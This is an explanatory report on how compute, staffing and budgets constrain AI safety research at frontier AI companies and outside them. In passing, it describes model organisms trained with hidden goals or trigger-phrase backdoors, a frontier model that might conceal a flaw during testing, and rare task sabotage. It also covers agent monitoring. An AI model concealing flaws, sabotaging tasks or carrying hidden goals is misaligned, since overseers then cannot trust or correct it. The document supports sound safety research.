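# How budgets, staff and compute affect AI safety research at AI companies

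## What counts as safety work and how an AI company divides its resources

AI safety research is work that produces knowledge or methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend, and for detecting when they do not. Universities, charities and government institutes do some of it, but much of it happens inside the companies that build frontier models (the most capable models of the day), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Anthropic (2026) says that effective safety research requires close contact with these models. The company has an obvious interest in that view, though outsiders can rarely retrain or inspect the internals of a model that its developer keeps private.

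A safety team at an AI company competes for money, recruits and chips with customer service operations and with capability research, which aims to make models do more, or do it more cheaply. Chips are the largest expense. An analysis by Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, puts computing at 57% to 70% of total spending at Anthropic and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to a repost on the blog Awesome Capital (2026). How managers divide the chips therefore does much to determine which safety studies can happen. Companies publish little about that division, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the allocation of computing be one of three figures the public can follow.

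### Compute and its units

Compute is processing capacity for training, testing and running AI models. The most basic unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as one multiplication. A chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour (engineers often say GPU-hour, after the graphics processors that do most of this work). Since companies rent many of their chips by the hour, chip-hours turn readily into dollars. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, use this conversion:

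Cost in dollars = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Dividing a training run's total operations by the chip's peak speed times utilisation gives the chip time it needs, and multiplying that by the hourly price gives the cost. Denain and Wu assume a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, utilisation of 15% to 35% for the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a run of 10^24 operations needs about 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Across the full ranges, the same run costs between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

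Analysts measure whole fleets by the electric power that the data centres can draw, in gigawatts, or by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts OpenAI at 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, or roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, up from about 100,000 two years earlier. It puts Anthropic at a million or more. Epoch AI calls these estimates tentative, and the one for Anthropic rests partly on an internal memo by its rival. A fleet of 1.7 million H100s running all year would supply about 15 billion chip-hours, so 1% of its capacity would be about 150 million chip-hours.

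Whether a compute budget is set in dollars or GPU-hours also matters when prices change. Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the price of a GPU-hour had risen by around 30% that year. With a fixed dollar budget, a safety team would have lost nearly a quarter of its GPU-hours to that increase, even if nobody had decided to cut its compute.

### What competes for the chips

AI companies use part of their computing power to answer customers' requests. This computation, called inference, grows with the number of users and the length of the tasks they set.

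The rest is mostly R&D compute, which a company uses for research, experiments and training. The most visible use is the final training run, which produces the model the company releases. Before that run, companies test new ideas on small models, repeat the tests at growing scale to see whether the gains hold, generate synthetic training data, and train whole models they never release. Companies also use their own models internally, and this use of compute is growing quickly. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Ghaffary reported for Bloomberg, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, that by August 2026 more than 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time.

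All of these uses can run on the same machines. In the filing for its planned share sale, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* examined, Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and says customer demand has consistently exceeded supply. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives an example from Josh You of Epoch AI of how such a shortage affects training plans. OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the growth pattern of its predecessors, the main phase of its training would have needed 10^27 FLOP and occupied about half of those chips for three months. Josh You called the idea "pretty irresponsible" because OpenAI needed the chips for customers and experiments.

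Denain and Wu estimated what share of R&D compute went to final training runs. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Because both companies had published most of their models, Denain and Wu could estimate the FLOP used to train each released model and convert it to dollars with the formula above. They matched each spending period to models released a quarter later, because a company pays for a model's development some months before releasing it.

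| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Final training runs | Everything else in R&D compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| MiniMax | Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |
| Z.ai | H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |

(The last column is simple subtraction.)

The individual percentages are uncertain. Much of MiniMax's figure comes from one family of models, Hailuo, and without it the share falls to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6% to 24%. Z.ai's total leaves out hardware that the company owns, so its true R&D spending is probably higher and its final-run share lower. Shares of spending also differ from shares of computation, because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do through failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If final runs achieved twice the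 utilisation of everything else, a 10% share of spending would be about 18% of the operations. These uncertainties don't change the main result that exploration cost these companies several times more than the runs that produced their products. Three companies are a small sample, but they differ widely in size, country and business model.

A final training run occupies a large block of chips for weeks or months, and part of that block can't be lent to another team for a few hours. Experiments come in many small pieces that managers can reorder from week to week. Most safety research also takes this form, such as training a small model with a deliberate flaw to see whether a test catches it, comparing several modified copies of a model, or putting a model through thousands of staged situations. A safety team's request therefore tends to join the same queue as a capability team's trial of a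 new training method, and when chips are short, an hour for one delays the other. This is an inference from how the work is structured, because Denain and Wu do not separate out safety. Teams also can't compete for all the spending in the table's last column, since some of it pays for synthetic data that the next final run needs.

### Safety research, safety operations and dual-use research

Safety work is spread across the uses described so far. Some of it happens in experiments, some alongside customer traffic and some within the final training run. This is the main reason two honest people can count it differently.

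Safety operations are recurring work that applies known methods, such as filtering out requests for help with weapons, monitoring what agents do, and running the standard tests before a release. Designing a monitor that catches a kind of misbehaviour the old one missed is safety research, but running that monitor is operations. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reported for Reuters that Anthropic screens every action its internal agents take before they carry it out, which meant more than a billion decisions in August 2026. Such screening grows with the number of agents at work, whether or not anyone learns anything new from it.

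Safety operations and safety research both protect people, and the models of a company that did only research would be dangerous to use. Spending on operations shows how heavily a company guards the models it has, while spending on research affects whether anyone will know how to guard the next ones. Public accounts can easily blur the two. When Anthropic published a safety share in September 2026, Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) described the work behind it as alignment (getting a model's behaviour to match human intentions), interpretability (working out from a model's internals how it reaches its outputs) and evaluation. Ghaffary called the same work "safety monitoring". Evaluation itself belongs to both categories, since inventing a test for deception is research but running an existing test on a new model is operations.

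Dual-use research is even harder to classify because it improves both safety and capability. Training on human feedback is the standard example. People pick the better of two answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict their choices so it can score new answers. Developers then train the first model to give answers that score well. This training makes the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests and less likely to insult users. It also makes it much better at following instructions, which is a large part of why people pay for the model.

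Whether compute spent on feedback training counts as safety work depends largely on the job. A study of whether feedback training teaches models to flatter the people who grade them is safety research by almost any definition. A study of how to get the same quality from fewer human comparisons could be classified either way. Denain and Wu count the routine use of feedback training on a model about to ship as part of the final training run, because they group this later stage of training with the first. Anyone who looks for safety work only among the experiments will therefore miss this kind of safety training.

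Suppose a company uses 100 million chip-hours for R&D in a quarter. Its safety researchers use 6 million, and another 4 million go to work on human feedback that serves safety and capabilities equally. The safety share of R&D compute is 6% if the shared work counts as capability research, 8% if the company splits it evenly and 10% if all of it counts as safety. According to Soni, Anthropic counted shared work as capability research and called its figures conservative for that reason. That rule is conservative, but a generous definition of evaluation could raise the safety share, so an outsider needs to know all the rules for sorting workloads before judging the result.

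### How the chosen total changes a percentage

A safety share is the fraction of a stated total that goes to safety, so it depends as much on the total as on the amount of safety work. The same invented company uses 6 million chip-hours for safety research. Its R&D compute is 100 million chip-hours, half for experiments and half for final training runs, synthetic data and internal agents. It uses another 200 million chip-hours to serve customers.

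| Total chosen | Chip-hours in the total | Safety research (6 million) as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All compute | 300 million | 2% |
| R&D compute | 100 million | 6% |
| Experiments only | 50 million | 12% |

The first and last rows are both accurate, so a critic of the company could quote the first and its press office could quote the last. The middle row, safety's share of R&D compute, is usually the most informative about how managers rank safety against capability, because it leaves out customer traffic, which rises and falls for commercial reasons. If the company's customers doubled their use next quarter, safety research would drop from 2% to 1.2% of all compute even though every experiment still ran as before. The share of R&D compute can also shift when safety work hasn't changed. A single large training run would raise the total and lower safety's share for that quarter, so a figure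 for one week or one month is a weak guide to a year.

The numerator and denominator of a safety share have to cover the same pool of compute. Filters on customer requests run on the serving side, so adding their chip-hours to the safety figure and then dividing by R&D compute mixes two pools and inflates the result. Two shares from one company may also describe different work. Anthropic's 6% is a share of all its R&D compute, while its 12% is a share of only the part that AI agents directed, so the two figures don't divide the same safety work by different totals, as the table does.

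Percentages also leave out the absolute amount of compute. Six percent of 100 million chip-hours is 6 million. If the company's R&D compute grew tenfold, it could cut the safety share to 1% and still give its safety researchers 10 million. The absolute amount matters more for what research is possible, while the share matters more for how fast safety knowledge grows compared with capability.

### Which input runs short

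A safety project needs compute, people who can think of good experiments and interpret the results, and money. Money pays for the other two, but hiring people and getting compute take time. A shortage of any of the three can hold the work back.

Suppose a safety team has ten full-time equivalents, each representing one person's full-time work or the same amount divided among several people. Each can design, launch and interpret experiments that use 20,000 chip-hours a month, so the team can use 200,000. If the company allots it 100,000, compute is the limit, and hiring ten more people would only lengthen the queue for chips. If the company allots 500,000, people are the limit and 300,000 chip-hours go unused, yet a report of allotted compute would show a generous safety share. If the team must rent its chips at $2 an hour with $250,000 a month, money is the limit, since that budget buys only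 125,000 chip-hours. The example ignores how real teams adjust when chips are scarce, by choosing smaller models or methods that need less compute.

An AI company cannot always fix a shortage of chips by spending more, at least not this year. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic links its current revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, and that compute bought at short notice typically costs the company more per unit. If a board doubled the safety budget tomorrow, the company would still have to take chips from another team or pay extra for new ones. Hiring is also slow, because few people have the skills and new researchers need time to learn the company's models and tools.

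AI agents have started to make the distinction between staff and compute less clear. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which nine agents worked on an open-ended safety research problem for more than 800 cumulative hours. They closed 97% of the performance gap that the task measured, while two human researchers had closed 23% in a week. The compute cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 per agent-hour, which is far less than an AI company pays a researcher. Anthropic reported this result itself, and the problem had a score that agents could try to raise, which many safety questions lack. Where such a score exists, a safety team with too few people can use compute instead, and its work then counts as both internal use of models and safety research.

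## Which safety research needs large amounts of compute

Two safety projects with the same number of researchers can differ ten-thousandfold in the compute they need. Most of the difference depends on the size of the model and whether the researchers train it or only run it. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the adjustable numbers that make up a model) for each token, or piece of a word, in the training text. Running a finished model takes about two. Renting one Nvidia H100 chip cost $2.74 an hour in mid-October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price and 25% utilisation, 10^24 operations cost about $3.1 million, based on the conversion Denain and Wu use.

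### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a very long list. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, an activation has 2,304 numbers, and the list may hold anywhere from 16,000 features to a million. Training minimises this quantity:

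Loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of features in use)

Here x is the activation and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, the second penalises using many features, and λ sets the balance between them. When training goes well, many of the features match something a person can name, such as fraudulent emails.

Training a single autoencoder takes little compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes a set of autoencoders that Google DeepMind released to the public, reports that eight of Google's older TPU chips took 45 milliseconds to process a batch of 4,096 activations when training an autoencoder with 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion activations take about a day, or about 195 chip-hours, plus the time needed to run the model and record the activations.

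The cost grew because Lieberum and colleagues wanted a complete set of autoencoders. The two smaller Gemma 2 models have 26 and 42 layers. Training two sizes of autoencoder at three places in every layer makes 408, and versions with different levels of sparsity brought the release to more than 2,000. The project used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. If GPT-3 took the usual figure of about 3.1 × 10^23 operations, a fifth of that would be about 70,000 H100-hours, or roughly $190,000 at the October price. That is a small sum for Google, but Lieberum and colleagues name the high cost of such suites as a limit on research outside industry.

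Storage and engineering were part of the obstacle. The project saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, more than 22 million gigabytes. Training one autoencoder at full speed meant reading over a gibibyte per second from disk. Even so, storing the data for 10 to 100 days cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating it once would have. Keeping it also let the researchers retrain an autoencoder with different settings.

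According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor's tools cover every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and required about 110 petabytes of storage, roughly five times as much as the earlier tools. They have more than a trillion parameters in total. The technical paper, also called *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), explains why following a computation across several layers takes so much more compute than examining one. In the simplest implementation, the number of operations grows with the square of the number of layers, so a ten-layer tool needs about a hundred times as many as a single-layer tool. The team reduced this to roughly proportional growth with code that skips inactive features, and it started the multi-layer tools from finished single-layer ones. Even so, it trained cross-layer transcoders, which imitate the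 model's computation across all layers, for only the two smallest models. For the other three, the multi-layer tools cover just four layers.

Testing new ideas about the tools takes far less compute. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on a single layer of Gemma-2-2B with 50 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope. The training took 12,207 updates, which would take about nine minutes at the speed of the Google DeepMind example. Researchers need a frontier model when they want to know what that particular model is doing. Outsiders can't do this work on any budget, because reading a model's activations requires its weights (the trained values of its parameters), which the company holds.

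### Training experiments and deliberately flawed models

Training experiments test how changes in training affect a model's behaviour. The cheapest kind is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further. Fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^20 operations, or 180 H100-hours, and costs about $500. Training the same model from scratch on 10 trillion tokens costs ten thousand times as much, about $5 million. Testing whether removing dangerous material from the training text makes a model safer may require training at least two models from scratch, one with the material and one without.

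In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. The compute it needs is less predictable because the model has to generate all the attempts first, and an attempt at a long programming task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Outsiders can study reinforcement learning on open models, but they usually can't study the training that produced a frontier model because the developer keeps the tasks, scoring rules and half-trained versions private.

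Researchers use deliberately flawed models, often called model organisms, as test cases. Someone building a lie detector for AI, for example, needs a model that is known to lie. Researchers fine-tune a model to have a flaw, such as a hidden goal or a tendency to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears, and then see whether a method or a team of colleagues can find it. McDougall and colleagues hope others will use their tools for such auditing games, among other uses. Training five copies of each of twenty kinds of flawed model, all from the 27-billion-parameter model above, would cost about $50,000.

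An outside group can afford to plant a flaw in a small model and test whether a detector catches it. But the same detector could miss a flaw in a frontier model, because a small model may act on its flaw reflexively, while a frontier model might reason about the test and conceal the flaw. Checking this requires planting flaws in a frontier model, which takes both the developer's permission and its chips.

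### Capability evaluations and theory

A dangerous-capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something harmful, such as break into a computer network. The testers run the model without training it, so the cost is the number of tasks multiplied by the attempts per task, the tokens per attempt and the price per token. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) by SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip industry, the firm was paying an average of about $5 per million tokens for AI models early in 2026. At that price, an evaluation with 200 tasks, ten attempts at each and a million tokens per attempt would cost $10,000. If the tasks were long enough to need 100 million tokens per attempt, it would cost $1 million.

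Small open models help testers find broken tasks before the real test, but they can't replace the frontier model, because the test measures that model's abilities. Testers also need a version of the frontier model that doesn't refuse requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. If the model is closed, only its developer can supply that version.

Theoretical research needs skilled people and time, but the least compute. It includes defining what it would mean for a model to be honest, proving that a training method has some property under stated assumptions, and working out what evidence would justify trusting a model with a task. If a theory predicts something measurable, a small open model is usually enough for a first test. Frontier access helps theorists mainly by letting them learn how companies train their models. Without that information, they may analyse a system that nobody builds.

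### The price of a large experiment

A safety team that runs 1,000 chips for 14 days uses 336,000 chip-hours (1,000 × 24 × 14), which cost $672,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. Twenty such runs in a year cost $13.4 million. SemiAnalysis put the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $2.35 an hour in March 2026, up from $1.70 in October 2025. For October 2026, EconoTimes gives $2.74 for actual rentals and a preliminary median of $3.53 for advertised rates.

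| Price basis | Per chip-hour | One run | Twenty runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round assumption | $2.00 | $672,000 | $13.4 million |
| One-year contract, March 2026 | $2.35 | $790,000 | $15.8 million |
| Actual rentals, October 2026 | $2.74 | $921,000 | $18.4 million |
| Advertised rates, October 2026 | $3.53 | $1.19 million | $23.7 million |

The rental price is the best guide to what chips are worth to a company that could use them for something else, although a company that owns chips or signed its contracts earlier may pay less. Even the lowest total exceeds the pay of the people who would run the experiments. OpenAI advertises $295,000 to $500,000 a year plus equity for an alignment researcher, so ten of them cost $3 million to $5 million in base pay. Twenty runs at the $2.74 rental price cost about four to six times that. If equity and overheads doubled the cost of each person, the chips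 would still cost roughly two to three times as much as the team. Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* describes the work as building and running machine learning experiments, so hiring more researchers also increases the demand for chips.

The same programme of twenty runs uses 6.7 million chip-hours, less than 0.05% of what OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could supply in a year. At 25% utilisation, a single run performs about 3 × 10^23 operations. That is close to the total used to train GPT-3, but only 0.03% of the 10^27 operations that Josh You considered for GPT-5. A safety team with 1,000 chips for two weeks can therefore fine-tune a frontier model extensively or train a small model from scratch, but it can't retrain a frontier model under different conditions.

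### What happens when chips are short

The easiest way to save compute is to use a smaller model. Under the rule of thumb for training, a 1-billion-parameter model needs one twenty-seventh as much compute per token as a 27-billion-parameter one. However, the results may hold only for small models.

Running fewer repetitions weakens a study in ways that are harder to notice. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 10,000. To have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once, testers need about 30,000 trials (roughly three divided by the rate). With 3,000 trials the chance falls to 26%, so finding no sabotage would be very weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. At a million tokens per trial and $5 per million tokens, the larger test costs $150,000 and the smaller one $15,000. Training experiments have a similar problem, because two runs with identical settings can differ by chance. A team that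 can afford only one run of each kind can't tell whether a difference between them is due to chance or to the effect it is looking for.

Queues slow down even experiments that need little compute. In the simplest model, with one machine and requests arriving at random, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the length of a job, where u is the fraction of time the machine is busy. A two-day experiment waits 8 days on a machine that is busy 80% of the time and 38 days on one that is busy 95% of the time. A researcher who needs each result before choosing the next experiment can run about 36 experiments a year in the first case and 9 in the second. Real clusters have many machines, and their priority rules shorten the wait for favoured teams and lengthen it for the others.

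Researchers never pursue some questions because they can't get the compute. Managers may refuse a request, as OpenAI's reportedly did with one safety team's requests for chips, or researchers may stop asking for compute they don't expect to get. These losses are the hardest to measure because experiments that never run don't produce papers.

### Researchers outside the companies

Researchers at universities and nonprofits depend on others for chips and on companies for models. They can usually send requests to a closed model and read its answers, and they can sometimes fine-tune it through a service the company controls. This access is enough for many evaluations. Interpretability research and most work on flawed models require the weights, so outside researchers do this work on open models such as Gemma and Llama.

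Researchers also depend on what others have already trained. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) relies on ready-made autoencoders from Gemma Scope and a similar set for Llama. It reports that there are no public transcoders for Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Pythia-70M. Transcoders are a related tool that imitates one step of a model's computation. Pythia-70M is so small that the price of chips can't fully explain why it has none. Someone also has to train the transcoders, check them and publish them in a usable form.

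Researchers outside AI companies have trouble renting many chips for a short time. SemiAnalysis, which also helps customers find chips and so sees many rental deals, reported early in 2026 that on-demand rentals had sold out for every type of GPU. When it looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Most large providers prefer contracts of at least a year. A group that needs 1,000 chips for two weeks might therefore have to rent them for a year, which would cost about $20.6 million instead of $790,000. A team inside an AI company can borrow that many chips from the company's fleet for two weeks.

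Donations and public supercomputers fill part of the gap. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) used a grant from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy and computing from the cloud company CoreWeave for *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. The finished tools they released were for a model with 1 billion parameters. The British public supercomputer Isambard-AI has 5,500 Nvidia chips, according to *UK boosts AI ambitions with $1.3B investment* (Tomás, 2025), and the government has promised about £1 billion for AI research computing by 2030. Safety researchers share those resources with every other field that uses AI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had about 300 times as many chips as Isambard-AI, counted in H100-equivalents.

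In October 2026 Nvidia pledged computing worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Most of it is for the wider research community. The rest supports two new laboratories, one led by Oxford and University College London and the other by Imperial College London. CNA's *Nvidia pledges $250 million to UK AI safety research* links the pledge to Britain's effort to lead in testing AI systems, although the country has no major AI developer of its own.

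At $2.74 an hour, $50 million buys about 18 million chip-hours, enough to run about 2,080 H100s all year or to pay for 54 runs of the size costed above. At the advertised rate of $3.53, the same money buys 42 runs. For academics, 18 million chip-hours would be a large addition, equal to more than a third of Isambard-AI's yearly capacity if each of its chips counts as one H100, but it is only about 0.12% of what OpenAI's fleet could supply.

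How much compute the donation provides depends on how Nvidia values it, since $50 million buys fewer chip-hours at list prices than at cost. Nvidia also sells the chips, and its British cloud partners will deliver the computing, so the gift supports its own market. Some of the work listed in the pledge, such as new open-source AI architectures, could improve capability as much as safety. The pledge provides compute but not access to frontier models. A British team could use it to train flawed versions of a large open model, but couldn't examine the internals of a closed one.

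The AI Safety Fund gives money instead. OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023) describes how the members of that industry body, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, created the fund with several philanthropic funders. They initially committed over $10 million to support independent researchers, mainly for new evaluations and for red teaming, the deliberate probing of models for harmful behaviour. If spent entirely on chips at the October 2026 price, $10 million would pay for about eleven 1,000-chip runs. It goes much further on evaluations, where a modest grant can pay for people and tokens.

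### Whether good safety work needs much compute

A sceptic could argue that good safety research is rarely short of chips, and the figures above give this considerable support. Theory needs almost no compute, planting a flaw in an open model can cost $500, and a useful evaluation can cost $10,000. Expensive methods also aren't always worth the money. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have no agreed measure of how good a sparse autoencoder is, and still list comparison with simpler methods as an open problem. Probing, one such method, fits a small classifier to a model's activations at a fraction of the cost. If probes can find deception as well as autoencoders can, much of the compute used for complete suites of autoencoders would have been more useful elsewhere.

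However, studies that use little compute often rely on expensive work that someone else paid for. The nine-minute autoencoder experiment used an open model that Google had trained, and drew on the Gemma Scope release for its comparisons. The large number of small studies is also weak evidence that small studies are enough, because researchers outside the companies study what they can afford. The disagreement is about whether findings from small models hold for large ones. Google DeepMind says that some safety problems arise only in larger, modern models, and gives this as a reason for extending its tools to models with 27 billion parameters. If that is right, small studies can produce and narrow down ideas, but some of those ideas then need a test at full scale.

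One 1,000-chip run costs as much as fine-tuning the 27-billion-parameter model more than 1,800 times. Most safety projects therefore need only a small, steady supply of chips. The few that test whether a finding holds in a frontier model need many chips at once, and if the model is closed, only its developer can provide both the chips and the weights.

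## How far staff and compute can replace each other

Staff and compute can partly replace each other on a safety team. The earlier example of a ten-person team left this out. It assumed that each researcher could use at most 20,000 chip-hours a month, and that extra staff or extra compute alone would be no use. A team that is short of people can test twenty settings instead of working out which one is likely to be best. Researchers who are short of chips can plan their experiments more carefully or stop unpromising runs early. The better these adjustments work, the less research a team loses when managers cut its compute.

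### The production function

Economists study this trade-off with a production function, a formula that converts quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. Debates about AI research mostly use one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [aL^r + (1 − a)K^r]^(1/r)

Y is research output, L is staff and K is compute. Each is easiest to measure relative to the team's present level, so all three start at 1. The weight a, between 0 and 1, determines how much output depends on staff. From the starting point, 1% more staff raises output by about a%, and 1% more compute raises it by about (1 − a)%. The exponent r, which can be any number up to 1, determines how easily one input can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is 1 ÷ (1 − r).

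An elasticity of zero means staff and compute work only in fixed proportions, as in the ten-person example. Economists call inputs complements when the elasticity is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. At exactly 1, r is zero and the formula is undefined, so economists use the value it approaches, L^a × K^(1 − a).

Suppose a is 0.5 and the elasticity is 0.5, which makes r equal to −1. If managers cut compute by 90%, the staff term stays at 0.5, but the compute term rises from 0.5 to 5, because 0.1 to the power −1 is 10. The sum is 5.5, and raising that to the power −1 gives an output of 0.18. The same calculation for other elasticities gives these results:

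| Elasticity | Output after a 90% cut in compute | Output with ten times the staff | Staff needed to undo the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 times as many |
| 2 | 0.43 | 4.3 | 2.8 times as many |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited hiring after the cut would raise output only to 0.2. The cases in the second and third columns both have ten times as much staff per unit of compute as before, but the third has ten times as much of each, so in this formula its output is ten times as high. The formula leaves out the effort of coordinating a team and differences in how productive its members are.

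If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute puts a ceiling on output. With a at 0.5, an elasticity of 0.5 puts that ceiling at twice present output. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) is a research note on whether AI could rapidly improve its own algorithms without more hardware. It cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, which implies a ceiling of about five times present output. Forethought gives several reasons not to apply this estimate to AI research. Such estimates often come from data in which the ratio of the two inputs varied only about twofold, and they count extra workers but not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier replacement, perhaps because firms have had time to reorganise.

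### Estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies directly. They collected 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company for one year. DeepMind supplies 11 of them. The method assumes that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wants to do. In that case:

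ln(research compute per employee) = constant + elasticity × ln(wage ÷ price of compute)

If wages double relative to the price of compute and companies respond by doubling their compute per employee, the elasticity is 1; if they quadruple it, the elasticity is 2. Whitfill and Wu estimated 2.58, so in this version staff and compute can easily replace each other.

They then tried a second version that replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, because a given amount of compute allows fewer useful experiments as frontier models grow. This number is research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well small experiments predict large ones. The second version gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity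 of zero would mean that extra staff achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The two versions give different results because the price of a single operation fell steeply relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same years, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If compute is measured in operations, they shifted spending towards an input that had become cheaper, as buyers do when one input can replace another. If it is measured in near-frontier experiments, they shifted spending towards an input that had become more expensive, which suggests they couldn't use staff instead.

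Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with other samples and another way of calculating the price of compute:

| Data | Elasticity, using compute | Elasticity, using frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. But the estimate of 0.89 is below 1, so the evidence that staff and compute are substitutes depends partly on how one prices the chips.

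The data are also weak. The headcounts don't separate researchers from sales or operations staff, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu had no data series for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company in every year. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would change only the constant in the equation, but if it drifted over the decade, it could distort both estimates.

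This assumption weakens the frontier-experiment version most. If research compute is always a third of training compute, every company can always run the same number of frontier experiments, so the data can't show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, which helps explain why the equation accounts for 98% of the variation. Forethought separately objects to the idea behind this version. It argues that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade, yet algorithms have kept improving.

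*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), whose nine authors include Whitfill and Wu, calls the findings inconclusive. It also cites Epoch AI's estimate that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024. A ratio of one to three would put that share at 75%. The sources may draw the line between research and training differently, but the gap is large.

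Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of staff and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. The answers would have to be precise. If a is 0.5, doubling the staff raises output by 33% when the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% when it is 2, and few managers could tell those increases apart. Asking about tenfold changes would distinguish the two elasticities much better, but managers have less experience of such changes.

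### What may not apply to safety research

Whitfill and Wu define output as the quality of a company's algorithms, which determines how much capability it gets from a given amount of compute. Safety research has no comparable measure of output, and it includes very different kinds of work. Losing 90% of their compute may barely affect a theorist's work, while someone testing a deception detector on a frontier model may have to stop. A single elasticity for the whole field would hide this difference, which matters most to a manager deciding which project's compute to cut.

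The assumption that buyers choose the cheapest mix of staff and compute is also less plausible for a safety team. A company can decide whether to spend its next million dollars on salaries or chips, but a safety team usually has to work with the compute that managers allot. If the team has many researchers and few chips, this may reflect the company's priorities rather than how well researchers can replace chips.

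More efficient algorithms may also help safety teams less. Forethought notes that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability, so research can speed up without new chips. This helps safety researchers who can answer their questions with a model of fixed ability. But a researcher who needs to know whether the newest model conceals its goals has to study that model, and developers tend to use efficiency gains to make the next model more capable. The frontier-experiment version is probably more accurate for such work, despite its poor data.

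The elasticity of substitution between staff and compute is likely to be lower over a quarter than over several years, because a team that loses its chips needs time to redesign its research. Annual data from growing companies can't show how a sudden cut affects one team.

### How AI agents turn compute into labour

AI agents change the calculation because they let a team use compute in place of staff as well as for experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the limiting case, an AI system that can do everything a human researcher does:

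Total labour = human staff + (compute for running AI × efficiency of its algorithms) ÷ compute needed per AI researcher

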